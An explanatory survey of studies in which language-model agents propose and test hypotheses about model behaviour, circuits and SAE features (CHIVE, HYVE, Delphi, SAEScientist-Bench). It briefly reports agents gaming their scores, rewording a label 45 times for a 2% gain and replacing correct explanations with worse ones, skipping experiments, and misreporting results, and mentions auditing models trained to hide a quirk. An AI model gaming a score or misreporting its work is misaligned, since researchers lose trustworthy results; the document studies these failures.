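*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates much of this procedure. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating agent looks for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 experiments, trying both to confirm its own explanation and to refute the main rival explanations. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the agent cannot change the definition of the behaviour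 partway through.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when asked what numbers a function called randomNum(max, min) returns. Gemma might be unable to follow the arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" might mislead it. If the arithmetic were the problem, renaming the parameters "a" and "b" should make little difference. After the change, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

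The same approach works for hypotheses about a model's internals. When the main name mover heads are ablated, backup name movers might compensate because they detect the missing output. Alternatively, the ablation might shrink the residual stream, so that normalisation magnifies whatever the other heads write. A researcher could test the second explanation by repeating the ablation with the normalisation factor fixed at its usual value. Magnification was the cause if the compensation disappears, but not if it survives intact.

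### What interpretability tools add to guessing

Researchers often justify interpretability tools by saying that they suggest hypotheses, even if their outputs are too unreliable to settle anything. Karvonen and colleagues checked this claim against four published cases in which researchers had credited a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words, with finding the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another, a model ignored a calculator's wrong output because it had already worked out the answer itself.

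Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked for the five most likely hypotheses. They repeated this ten times for each model and behaviour. The published cause was among the first three hypotheses in 74 of the 80 lists, and in at least 6 of the 10 lists for every pairing of model and behaviour.

This guess-only baseline helps researchers credit a tool only for what it adds. A researcher who reads a suggestive description of some activations may supply most of the hypothesis without noticing. Asking an assistant for guesses before anyone looks at the tool's output takes almost no effort, and researchers who claim that a tool discovered a cause should report the baseline's result.

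Four cases are not many, however. The researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Both models finished training before the autoencoder paper came out, but their training data may have included earlier work on similar behaviours. Someone also still has to find out which of the three guesses is right. Karvonen and colleagues think that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to produce an approximately correct cause, though they have not tested that figure. If they are right, the harder part is finding out which hypothesis is correct.

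They did test whether tools help distinguish between hypotheses. An agent predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour, with or without access to activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations), natural-language autoencoders or SAEs. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The agent could not intervene on the model, so the experiment did not test whether patching or ablation would help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists getting clear gains from such tools as an open challenge.

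There is still a good case for using these tools to generate hypotheses. The guess-only baseline starts from a description of the behaviour, so someone has to notice the behaviour first. A tool can scan thousands of transcripts for patterns that nobody thought to look for, which fits Nanda's experience with SAEs. Tools have also helped in tests where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk. Such narrow training tends to leave the model with active concepts that don't appear in the prompt, and these reveal the quirk. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt, where an assistant can read it without a tool.

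### Hypotheses from summaries and from SAE features

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scanning a large collection of data. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and then asked how its play had changed during training.

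For the first set of hypotheses, one model summarised 900 game transcripts and then summarised the summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 hypotheses from the result. For the other hypotheses, the researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma with an existing SAE and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training. These features represent the text of the games, not the internals of the model that played them. A language model labelled the features and grouped similar ones into meta-features.

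To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed LLM judges two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if it made the judges significantly more accurate:

| Source of hypotheses | Significant | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 3 of 14 | 0.90 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 |
| SAE meta-features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 |

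Three Diplomacy experts rated the summariser's hypotheses highest, yet those hypotheses did worst in the test. Si and colleagues found the same problem with project ideas, which can impress experts but fail when somebody tries them.

The test was probably unfair to the summariser, though, because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long and the summariser's hypotheses tended to concern strategy over a whole game, such as proposing a pact while planning to attack. A reader can spot a player calling himself Napoleon in an excerpt that short, but a betrayal may take dozens of pages. Yan and colleagues print six of the summariser's hypotheses, all with p-values above 0.4, so readers cannot see which three passed.

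A second study with 32 people gave less favourable results for the SAEs. Some of the SAE hypotheses helped a great deal, and one about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching to foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no examples of it. Only one of the summariser's hypotheses helped. It makes sense for a researcher with a large set of transcripts to use both methods and to test the summariser's broader claims on whole games.

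### Triage by model prediction

Choosing which hypotheses to test is only worthwhile when the tests take a lot of time or money. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to the investigating model, and patching a head in GPT-2 small takes seconds, so a researcher can usually test every hypothesis of this kind. Training a new SAE or running a month-long project takes far more, so it would help if an assistant could predict which of these efforts would succeed.

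*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that standard models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas. Newer models have had some success at a similar task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, meaning that the two shared about half of their variation. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a predictor ranks first has √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For an R² of 0.49, that is 70%.

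Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. All five models underestimated large effects, so their predictions are better suited to ranking ideas than to rejecting every idea below a fixed predicted effect. The test may have been easier than real triage because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, whereas real proposals all aim to improve it.

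Records of past experiments help in choosing new ones more than a better model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the results of earlier experiments in the same setting and asked it to rank new ones. Across five settings, the records raised the average rank correlation with the true order from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to choose 3 of 16 candidates, the gain it lost by missing the best one fell by 58% on average. In one setting with 13 models, the weakest model with records ranked experiments better than the strongest model without them. These results are a good reason to keep a log of every experiment, especially failed ones.

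All of this work predicts benchmark scores, and predicting that a change will raise a score is different from judging whether a hypothesis is true. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, November 2026) comes closer to judging truth. Models made claims about how design choices in a neural network interact, for instance that one change helps more when another part has a certain setting. Yang and Shi had complete tables of results, so they could check every claim exactly, and they wrote down their criteria for success before running each stage.

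When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simply wrote ten claims, 79% were true. When it drafted 30 and chose ten in a separate call, 83% were true. The instruction for choosing was to keep claims that Sonnet believed but expected other models to doubt. An instruction to keep the likeliest claims gave 82%, so the choice of rule hardly affected how many were true. It did affect how surprising they were. Yang and Shi measured this with

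R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave it, after calibration. A true claim that the panel rated at 0.3 adds 0.7, while a false claim with the same rating subtracts 0.3. The separate selection step raised R by 1.77 per ten claims. The result holds for one model on one benchmark, and much of it comes from about ten claims that kept recurring.

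It is also unclear how Sonnet made its choices. Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely each claim was, and within the pools of 30 its answers separated true claims from false ones no better than chance. The probabilities an assistant assigns to its own hypotheses may therefore not help a researcher tell which are true.

When Yang and Shi had a program revise the prompts to raise an LLM judge's ratings for novelty and quality, the ratings rose but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. For Claude Opus 5.5 on one benchmark, it fell from 87% to 28%. The revised prompts banned two types of claim as too obvious, and those were the types most often true. This result comes from a single set of revised prompts, but it is clear evidence against ranking hypotheses by how novel they sound.

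### What triage gains and what it costs

Suppose that an assistant proposes 40 hypotheses, of which 4 are true. Each test has 80% power, so it detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time, and it wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. If the researcher tests T true and F false hypotheses, the expected share of positive results that are true is about

0.8T / (0.8T + 0.05F)

Triage in this invented example keeps 12 hypotheses, 3 true and 9 false. The table compares that with testing everything and with picking 12 at random:

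| Choice | Tests | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | Positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 40 | 40 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Triage to 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.45 | 84% |
| Pick 12 at random | 12 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 64% |

Triage makes a positive result more trustworthy and saves 28 tests, but the researcher also discards one true hypothesis without testing it. Picking at random would save as many tests but leave the share of positive results that are true at 64%, so the improvement depends entirely on the assistant's ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The researcher can check this ability by testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses. If they succeed as often as the ones the assistant kept, the triage is no better than picking at random.

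When tests take little time and compute, the researcher can do better by testing all 40 hypotheses and then repeating the test on fresh data for the five or so that come out positive. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, this leaves an average of 2.56 true positives and 0.09 false ones, so about 97% of the surviving results are true. This takes about 45 tests instead of 12, but it yields slightly more true positives than triage and far fewer false ones.

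Triage may discard the most interesting hypotheses. When Yang and Shi told Sonnet to keep its most likely claims, it rejected all 76 claims of the least obvious type, 35 of which were true. A researcher who can run 12 tests could reserve two or three for hypotheses that the assistant ranked low.

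## Having an agent explain circuits and features

Hypotheses about what a single component does are usually quick to test, so an agent can propose one, test it and try again without first deciding which hypotheses are worth testing. Researchers have built agents that explain the attention heads and MLP layers in a known circuit. Other agents explain SAE features or search a large dictionary for the feature that best represents a concept.

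### How HYVE explains a circuit

Khan and colleagues call their agent HYVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". It receives the model, a list of the components in the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It then takes the components one at a time:

1. **Observe.** HYVE plans how to describe the component's behaviour, writes and runs the code, and summarises the result. It can read attention patterns and activations at this stage, but it must not change them.
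2. **Hypothesise.** It states what the component computes, which tokens or positions it reads, and what it contributes to later components.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and writes down what the hypothesis predicts. It then runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

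When HYVE refutes a hypothesis, it must name the claim that the evidence contradicts. It then returns to the second stage with the refuted hypothesis in its prompt, and the next proposal must address why the last one failed. HYVE gets three attempts per component. If none succeeds, it keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on. The report should state which explanations are tentative, because a reader who sees only the final explanations could mistake a refuted claim for a finding.

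HYVE can run code up to five times in each observation or validation stage. If the code crashes, HYVE reads the error message and revises the code.

Once HYVE has examined every component, it assigns each one a role from a fixed list and describes the component's function in a sentence. It also describes how information flows through the circuit and works out what task the model performs. Khan and colleagues withhold the list of roles until this point so that HYVE can describe each component freely before choosing its role.

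### A worked example

One of the test models is a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit consists of the MLP in layer 0 and attention head 1.2.

HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began by comparing the MLP layer's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while the outputs for the other letters were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. HYVE hypothesised that the layer detects whether the current letter is "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output for "x" with its output for "c", then did the reverse. The patching scores were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete switch, so the hypothesis, which was correct, passed the test.

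Head 1.2 attends equally to every position so far and averages the MLP layer's signal, which we can treat as 1 for "x" and 0 for any other letter. One of HYVE's explanations correctly described the head's output as the running fraction of "x"s, but wrongly described the head as attending mainly to the positions with an "x".

This may look like a small slip, but the mechanism HYVE described would give wrong answers. Suppose that k of the n letters so far are "x", and the head gives each "x" w times as much attention as any other letter. The weighted average is then

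wk / (wk + n − k)

With equal attention, w is 1 and the result is k/n, which is correct. If each "x" got three times as much attention, the output at the third position of the example would be 3/5 instead of 1/3.

One plan for validating this head was to replace its output with the mean and measure how the effect changed with the running fraction. This test can show that the model needs the head, but both explanations predict that. Looking at the attention pattern would have distinguished the two explanations.

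### Results on AgenticInterpBench

To score HYVE, Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, which contains 84 circuits with 163 annotated components. Each circuit began as a program in RASP, a language for computations that a transformer can carry out. A compiler turned the program into a transformer. For an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, researchers then trained a second transformer to use the same circuit with more natural-looking weights, so Khan and colleagues call the models semi-synthetic.

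The researchers can trace each component back to a variable in the source program, so they know what it does. They left out two versions of the IOI task because a model might have memorized the published answer. The circuits are small, averaging 1.94 components with a maximum of 10.

Each component has one of five roles:

- An indicator detects a property of a single token.
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for instance by counting.
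- A router copies content from one position to another.
- A mapper transforms each position separately.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the written descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten tasks. HYVE's results depended on the model running it:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
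|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| API cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Self-hosted |

The role-tag scores are less impressive than they look, because in this benchmark only attention heads can be aggregators or routers, and only MLP layers can have the other three roles. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%, without running anything. Qwen barely beat that. The component descriptions are a better test, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

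The task descriptions don't reveal much about the circuits either. HYVE can see the input–output examples when it describes the task, and its instructions are to trust the examples if the mechanisms conflict with them. A capable model could recognise a running fraction from a few sequences without understanding either component.

A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, suggests that an agent may skip experiments when it chooses its own steps. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits and the same information as HYVE, but let it decide how to proceed. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both identified the task 77% of the time. However, Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 cases it never loaded the model. HYVE also described the components better. Its fixed stages seem worthwhile mainly because they make the agent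 run an experiment it might otherwise skip.

### Why validation was the weak stage

For a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from HYVE's own observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41 and often lost points for adding details that the observations did not support.

Two annotators also rated whether the planned experiments would test the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 scored highest with 1.71 out of 2, followed by Gemini with 1.41, Claude with 1.24 and Qwen with 0.71. The annotators agreed only modestly on these ratings, so the order of the models is uncertain.

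One typical bad plan was for a model that detects spam keywords. HYVE hypothesised that an MLP layer gathers evidence from earlier tokens, but the layer actually detects keywords one token at a time. The plan was to patch the layer at spam positions, ablate one neuron and see whether performance fell. Performance could fall whether or not the layer used earlier tokens, so the experiment could not refute that part of the hypothesis.

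GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but 48% of its code runs ended in an error, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Common bugs included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because of the start-of-sequence marker. Better helper functions could prevent many of these bugs. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

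Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without the validation stage. The share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The quality of GPT-5.4's component descriptions hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. This makes sense if so many of its experiments crashed.

The evidence that validation is the main bottleneck is fairly good, but it doesn't rule out problems in the other stages. A hypothesis can fit an observation and still be wrong. The three commercial models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had seen, yet their descriptions scored only 0.46 to 0.59. More thorough observation might have ruled out some of the wrong hypotheses before any intervention. Removing the observation stage also lowered Claude's score on task descriptions by 18 points, more than removing validation did.

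### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

To see whether HYVE works on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues tested it on how Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". An earlier paper, which shares one author with theirs, had located the circuit for this task. That paper appeared after the assistants' reported training cutoffs, so the assistants are unlikely to have memorised its findings.

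Khan and colleagues chose ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and one is an MLP layer that helps with the arithmetic. The other four look important under the logit lens, but removing them makes almost no difference. The researchers included these four to see whether HYVE would be misled.

Three people rated the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, although it had written the best component descriptions on AgenticInterpBench. A high score on that benchmark's small synthetic circuits is therefore not enough to choose a model for real ones.

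Gemini often mistook logit-lens readings for proof that a component affected the answer. For the last MLP layer, the lens placed the correct answer among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but removing the layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

In the same case, with Claude running it, HYVE found that head 16.1 attended to the third number and proposed that it was one of the main heads carrying that number. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so HYVE rejected this hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. Ablating all three together did reduce accuracy. In the researchers' own tests, removing head 16.1 after disabling the other two lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%. An agent that stopped after one ablation would have dismissed the head as irrelevant, and could miss the backup name movers in the IOI circuit in the same way.

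This is encouraging, but it is one circuit with ten components, and Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves.

### Faults in automatic feature labels

Researchers have used language models to label neurons since at least 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI prompted a model with the texts that activated each neuron. In 2024, the agent MAIA tested such labels on vision models by generating and editing images.

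A single SAE can have over 100,000 features, which is too many for people to label by hand. Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, is widely used to label them automatically. It scores each label by giving it to a model and asking the model to predict which sentences activate the feature (detection) and whether highlighted tokens activate it (fuzzing).

In a post on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of them, or 38%, to be faulty:

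- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about predicting the next token.
- Two were factually wrong. One said "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or much too long. One spent 89 words on a pattern that Parkhamchuk and Payne described in 14.

Many of the scope errors arise because Delphi shows the model only the strongest activations. These often look tidy, but the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

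Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools to address each fault. It can sample weaker activations, look up which output tokens a feature promotes, and write its own test sentences. It can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. In one case, test sentences about music videos showed that a feature responded only to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. In another, Delphi had described a feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to words about television.

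These individual successes did not raise the average score. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of explanations for 27 features, including a set by human interpretability researchers who could also test prompts and steer the model:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
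| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts probably scored badly because their explanations were more careful. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The extra phrases describe the weaker activations better but make the explanation harder for the scoring model to apply. Another human explanation, which described a feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

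Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features are too messy for a short explanation. They call this weak evidence, and it may be weaker than they say. If the human explanations are better, the scores are a poor measure of quality and cannot show how close any method is to a ceiling. The scoring model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have handled the qualifications better. The human explanations may also not be much better. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria, and they report no independent ratings.

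*Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that some features seem impossible to interpret because labelling usually stops after one attempt. In its experiments, however, more attempts did not raise the average score, and they sometimes made an explanation worse. In one run, the agent tested four theories about a feature and then reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without running any more experiments. In several others, it found the right explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used steering, because the results could not raise its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the best-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. Anyone building such an agent should probably hide the score from it until it has submitted its answer.

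Some of Delphi's faults can be fixed without an agent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a pipeline that shows the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active. Some of the test texts activate a similar feature but not the labelled one, which should expose labels that are too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checking whether a label fits unrelated features equally well.

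Features that mainly affect the output need a different kind of description. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, then examines how the two are connected. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions were equivalent for only a minority, so a label that covers only the input will often be incomplete.

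### Refining explanations and discovering features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, present a system with two loops, one for explaining a feature and one for finding it in the first place. The explanation loop works as follows:

1. Start with one or more hypotheses, such as an ordinary label from a single prompt.
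2. For each hypothesis, write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and run them through the model.
3. Rank the hypotheses on seven measures and average the ranks. The measures include detection, fuzzing and the size of the gap between the two groups' activations.
4. Find the measures on which the best hypothesis is weak, write revised hypotheses and repeat.

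The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the top hypothesis stops changing. If two different hypotheses do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For one such feature, the two hypotheses were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. Another feature's original label mentioned knowledge and technology, but its revised label described the texts as informal French.

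Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. They call this a consistent improvement, but the comparison doesn't support that, because up to four refined hypotheses competed against a single original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would win 80% of the time by chance.

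The results for Gemini and Claude are close to chance. In the detailed results for one layer, each of Gemini's five candidates won between 17.5% and 24.5% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original explanation won 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so its revisions may have made the explanations worse on average. A fairer test would give the single-prompt method five attempts too, or compare the original only with the final revision.

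In the discovery loop, the user names a category, such as Spanish text, and the system assembles prompts for that category and others. It records how active every feature is on each prompt and groups prompts with similar activations. The system then runs statistical tests, corrected for the number of tests, to find features that are more active in one group than elsewhere, and drops features with small effects. An LLM judge screens the remaining features. For the Romance languages, it kept 18 of 2,453 candidates.

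The features that survived were significantly more active on prompts from their own category than on random ones, but this is not very informative because the system had selected them for much the same difference. A better test used neurons that other researchers had analysed by hand in a small transformer trained on Python code. The discovery loop found two of the four known neurons for handling quotation marks in under two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day. However, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had made single-quoted and double-quoted strings two of the 16 categories, so the system had been given a rough indication of what to look for. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so that neuron's activity could not distinguish the two categories.

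### Searching for a known concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of search on 20 tasks. In each, an agent receives a concept, such as cats, Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes test texts, and a tool reports which features they activate and how strongly. The agent can compare any number of candidates before submitting one.

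The benchmark scores the submitted feature in three ways, partly because reading a concept and influencing the output are different abilities. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature may predict sentiment, steer the model towards a sentiment, or contribute to the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. The first score compares how prominent the feature is with a reference feature that experts had chosen:

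Rank = 100 × 2r_E / (r_F + r_E)

To get r_F, the evaluator sorts all the features by their activation on texts about the concept and takes the submitted feature's average position. The reference feature's average position is r_E. A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100. The second score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from controls:

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

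Here A is the probability that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control does. The controls include confusable texts, such as English sentences about Portuguese. For the third score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears:

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_F − T_C) / 4)

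T_F is the average rating with the feature added. T_C is the average rating with no intervention or with a random direction added, whichever is higher. The overall score is the mean of the three:

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
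| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The top three are too close to rank, given how much their scores varied between runs. All the agents scored fairly close to the reference on Activation, but even the best reached only about half its score on Steering. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation, but part of the gap may exist because the agents' tool only measured activations, so they couldn't steer with a candidate before submitting it.

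The reference also had an advantage on Activation because, for most concepts, Tan and colleagues had checked the expert features on the same texts that they later used for scoring. The Rank score can be harsh even on a useful feature. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.8 against 85.0), so it would have suited a researcher who wanted to make the model write Portuguese. But its Rank score was 4, because its average position was 643 and the reference's was 13.

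The agents' mistakes are more informative than the ranking. In two cases, an agent designed a suitable test but misread the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English to isolate the effect of language, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a medical history that contained none. The activation was 70.25, which the agent dismissed as negligible in its report.

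Agents can also read such results correctly. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for the concept "cat" after finding that it was active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". Running more tests did not guarantee a better answer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 test texts per task but scored lower overall than Kimi K3, which averaged 39. A simple safeguard would be a program that rejects any feature that is more active on the agent's own control texts than on its target texts.

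### Choosing between a prompt, a pipeline and an agent

Cost matters most when there are many features to explain. Using GPT-4o mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured a cost of $0.0002 per feature for labeling with a single call and $0.0061 for their refinement loop. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature with Claude Haiku 4.5. At these rates, explaining a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $26 with single calls, $800 with the loop, and $51,000 to $223,000 with the agent. Some of the difference comes from model prices, but an agent also makes many more calls.

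Errors matter more when a claim depends on the explanation:

| Approach | Cost | Typical errors | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Usually under a cent, plus the time to gather the evidence | The answer fits the examples supplied but is too broad, or misses whatever the researcher left out | Ask for a rival explanation and test both |
| Fixed pipeline | From $0.0002 per feature | The same fault recurs across the dictionary, such as ignoring effects on the output | Inspect a random sample and repair the faulty step |
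| Agent | $0.006 to $1.70 per feature, or $0.40 to $1.76 per small circuit | Errors differ between runs: a skipped intervention, a misread number, a long pursuit of a higher score | Read the log and rerun the decisive experiment |

A single prompt works well for a first guess about one component. A fixed pipeline is the sensible choice for labelling a whole dictionary, if it uses difficult controls and examples from the full range of activations. There is only weak evidence that agents write better feature labels on average, and their results on published circuits are hard to interpret because the models may have memorised the answers. The main advantage of agents is that they can design an experiment for a particular case, as HYVE did for the backup head in Llama-3-8B.

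It therefore makes sense to save agents for the components and features that a conclusion depends on, and to require at least one intervention for each causal claim. Labelling 131,072 features with single calls and then having an agent investigate the 100 most important would cost roughly $65 to $196 at the prices above.

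## Testing whether an agent derived its answer or remembered it

Published circuits are a risky test for an agent that explains model components, because the model running the agent may have memorized them. Haklay and colleagues built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 to study how people evaluate these systems, and they came to doubt tests that score an agent by whether it reproduces published findings.

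### Scoring an agent against published explanations

The six tasks all come from earlier papers. Two are versions of IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. In the other four, a language model has to name a year later than a given one, finish an acronym, recall an object's colour, or recall which object is in a particular box. For each task, the agent explained the components of the published circuit one at a time. A language model then grouped the components that seemed to share a function and described each group.

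GPT-5 judged how well the explanations matched the published ones. There were three metrics:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose explanation matches the published role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the descriptions of the groups.
- Component assignment accuracy measures how many components land in the same group as in the published paper.

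The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all. By these metrics it looked competitive with the human experts, but it did only about as well as the one-shot pipeline. The extra experiments may have added little, the metrics may have missed what the experiments added, or both systems may have already memorized the answers. Haklay and colleagues found signs of the last two.

### Wrong and partial labels

The "previous token" label for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M is doubtful, and so are some labels for heads in LLaMA-7B. The paper on the box task labels 40 of that model's heads "value fetchers", meaning they should attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples and found that 28 gave the correct object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples. Head 14.13 did so in only 2%. For head 24.5, the top prediction under the logit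 lens was a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time.

The label could still be right for the group as a whole, since 40 heads can each contribute a little. But a system would probably lose marks for describing head 24.5 accurately.

Other labels are correct but incomplete. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more general account of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, originally labeled a negative name mover. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. In an IOI prompt, that token is the correct name. The paper attributes at least 76.9% of the head's role on the model's training distribution to this mechanism. An agent that worked this out for itself would have a better answer than the original label, but a judge comparing it with that label might still mark it down.

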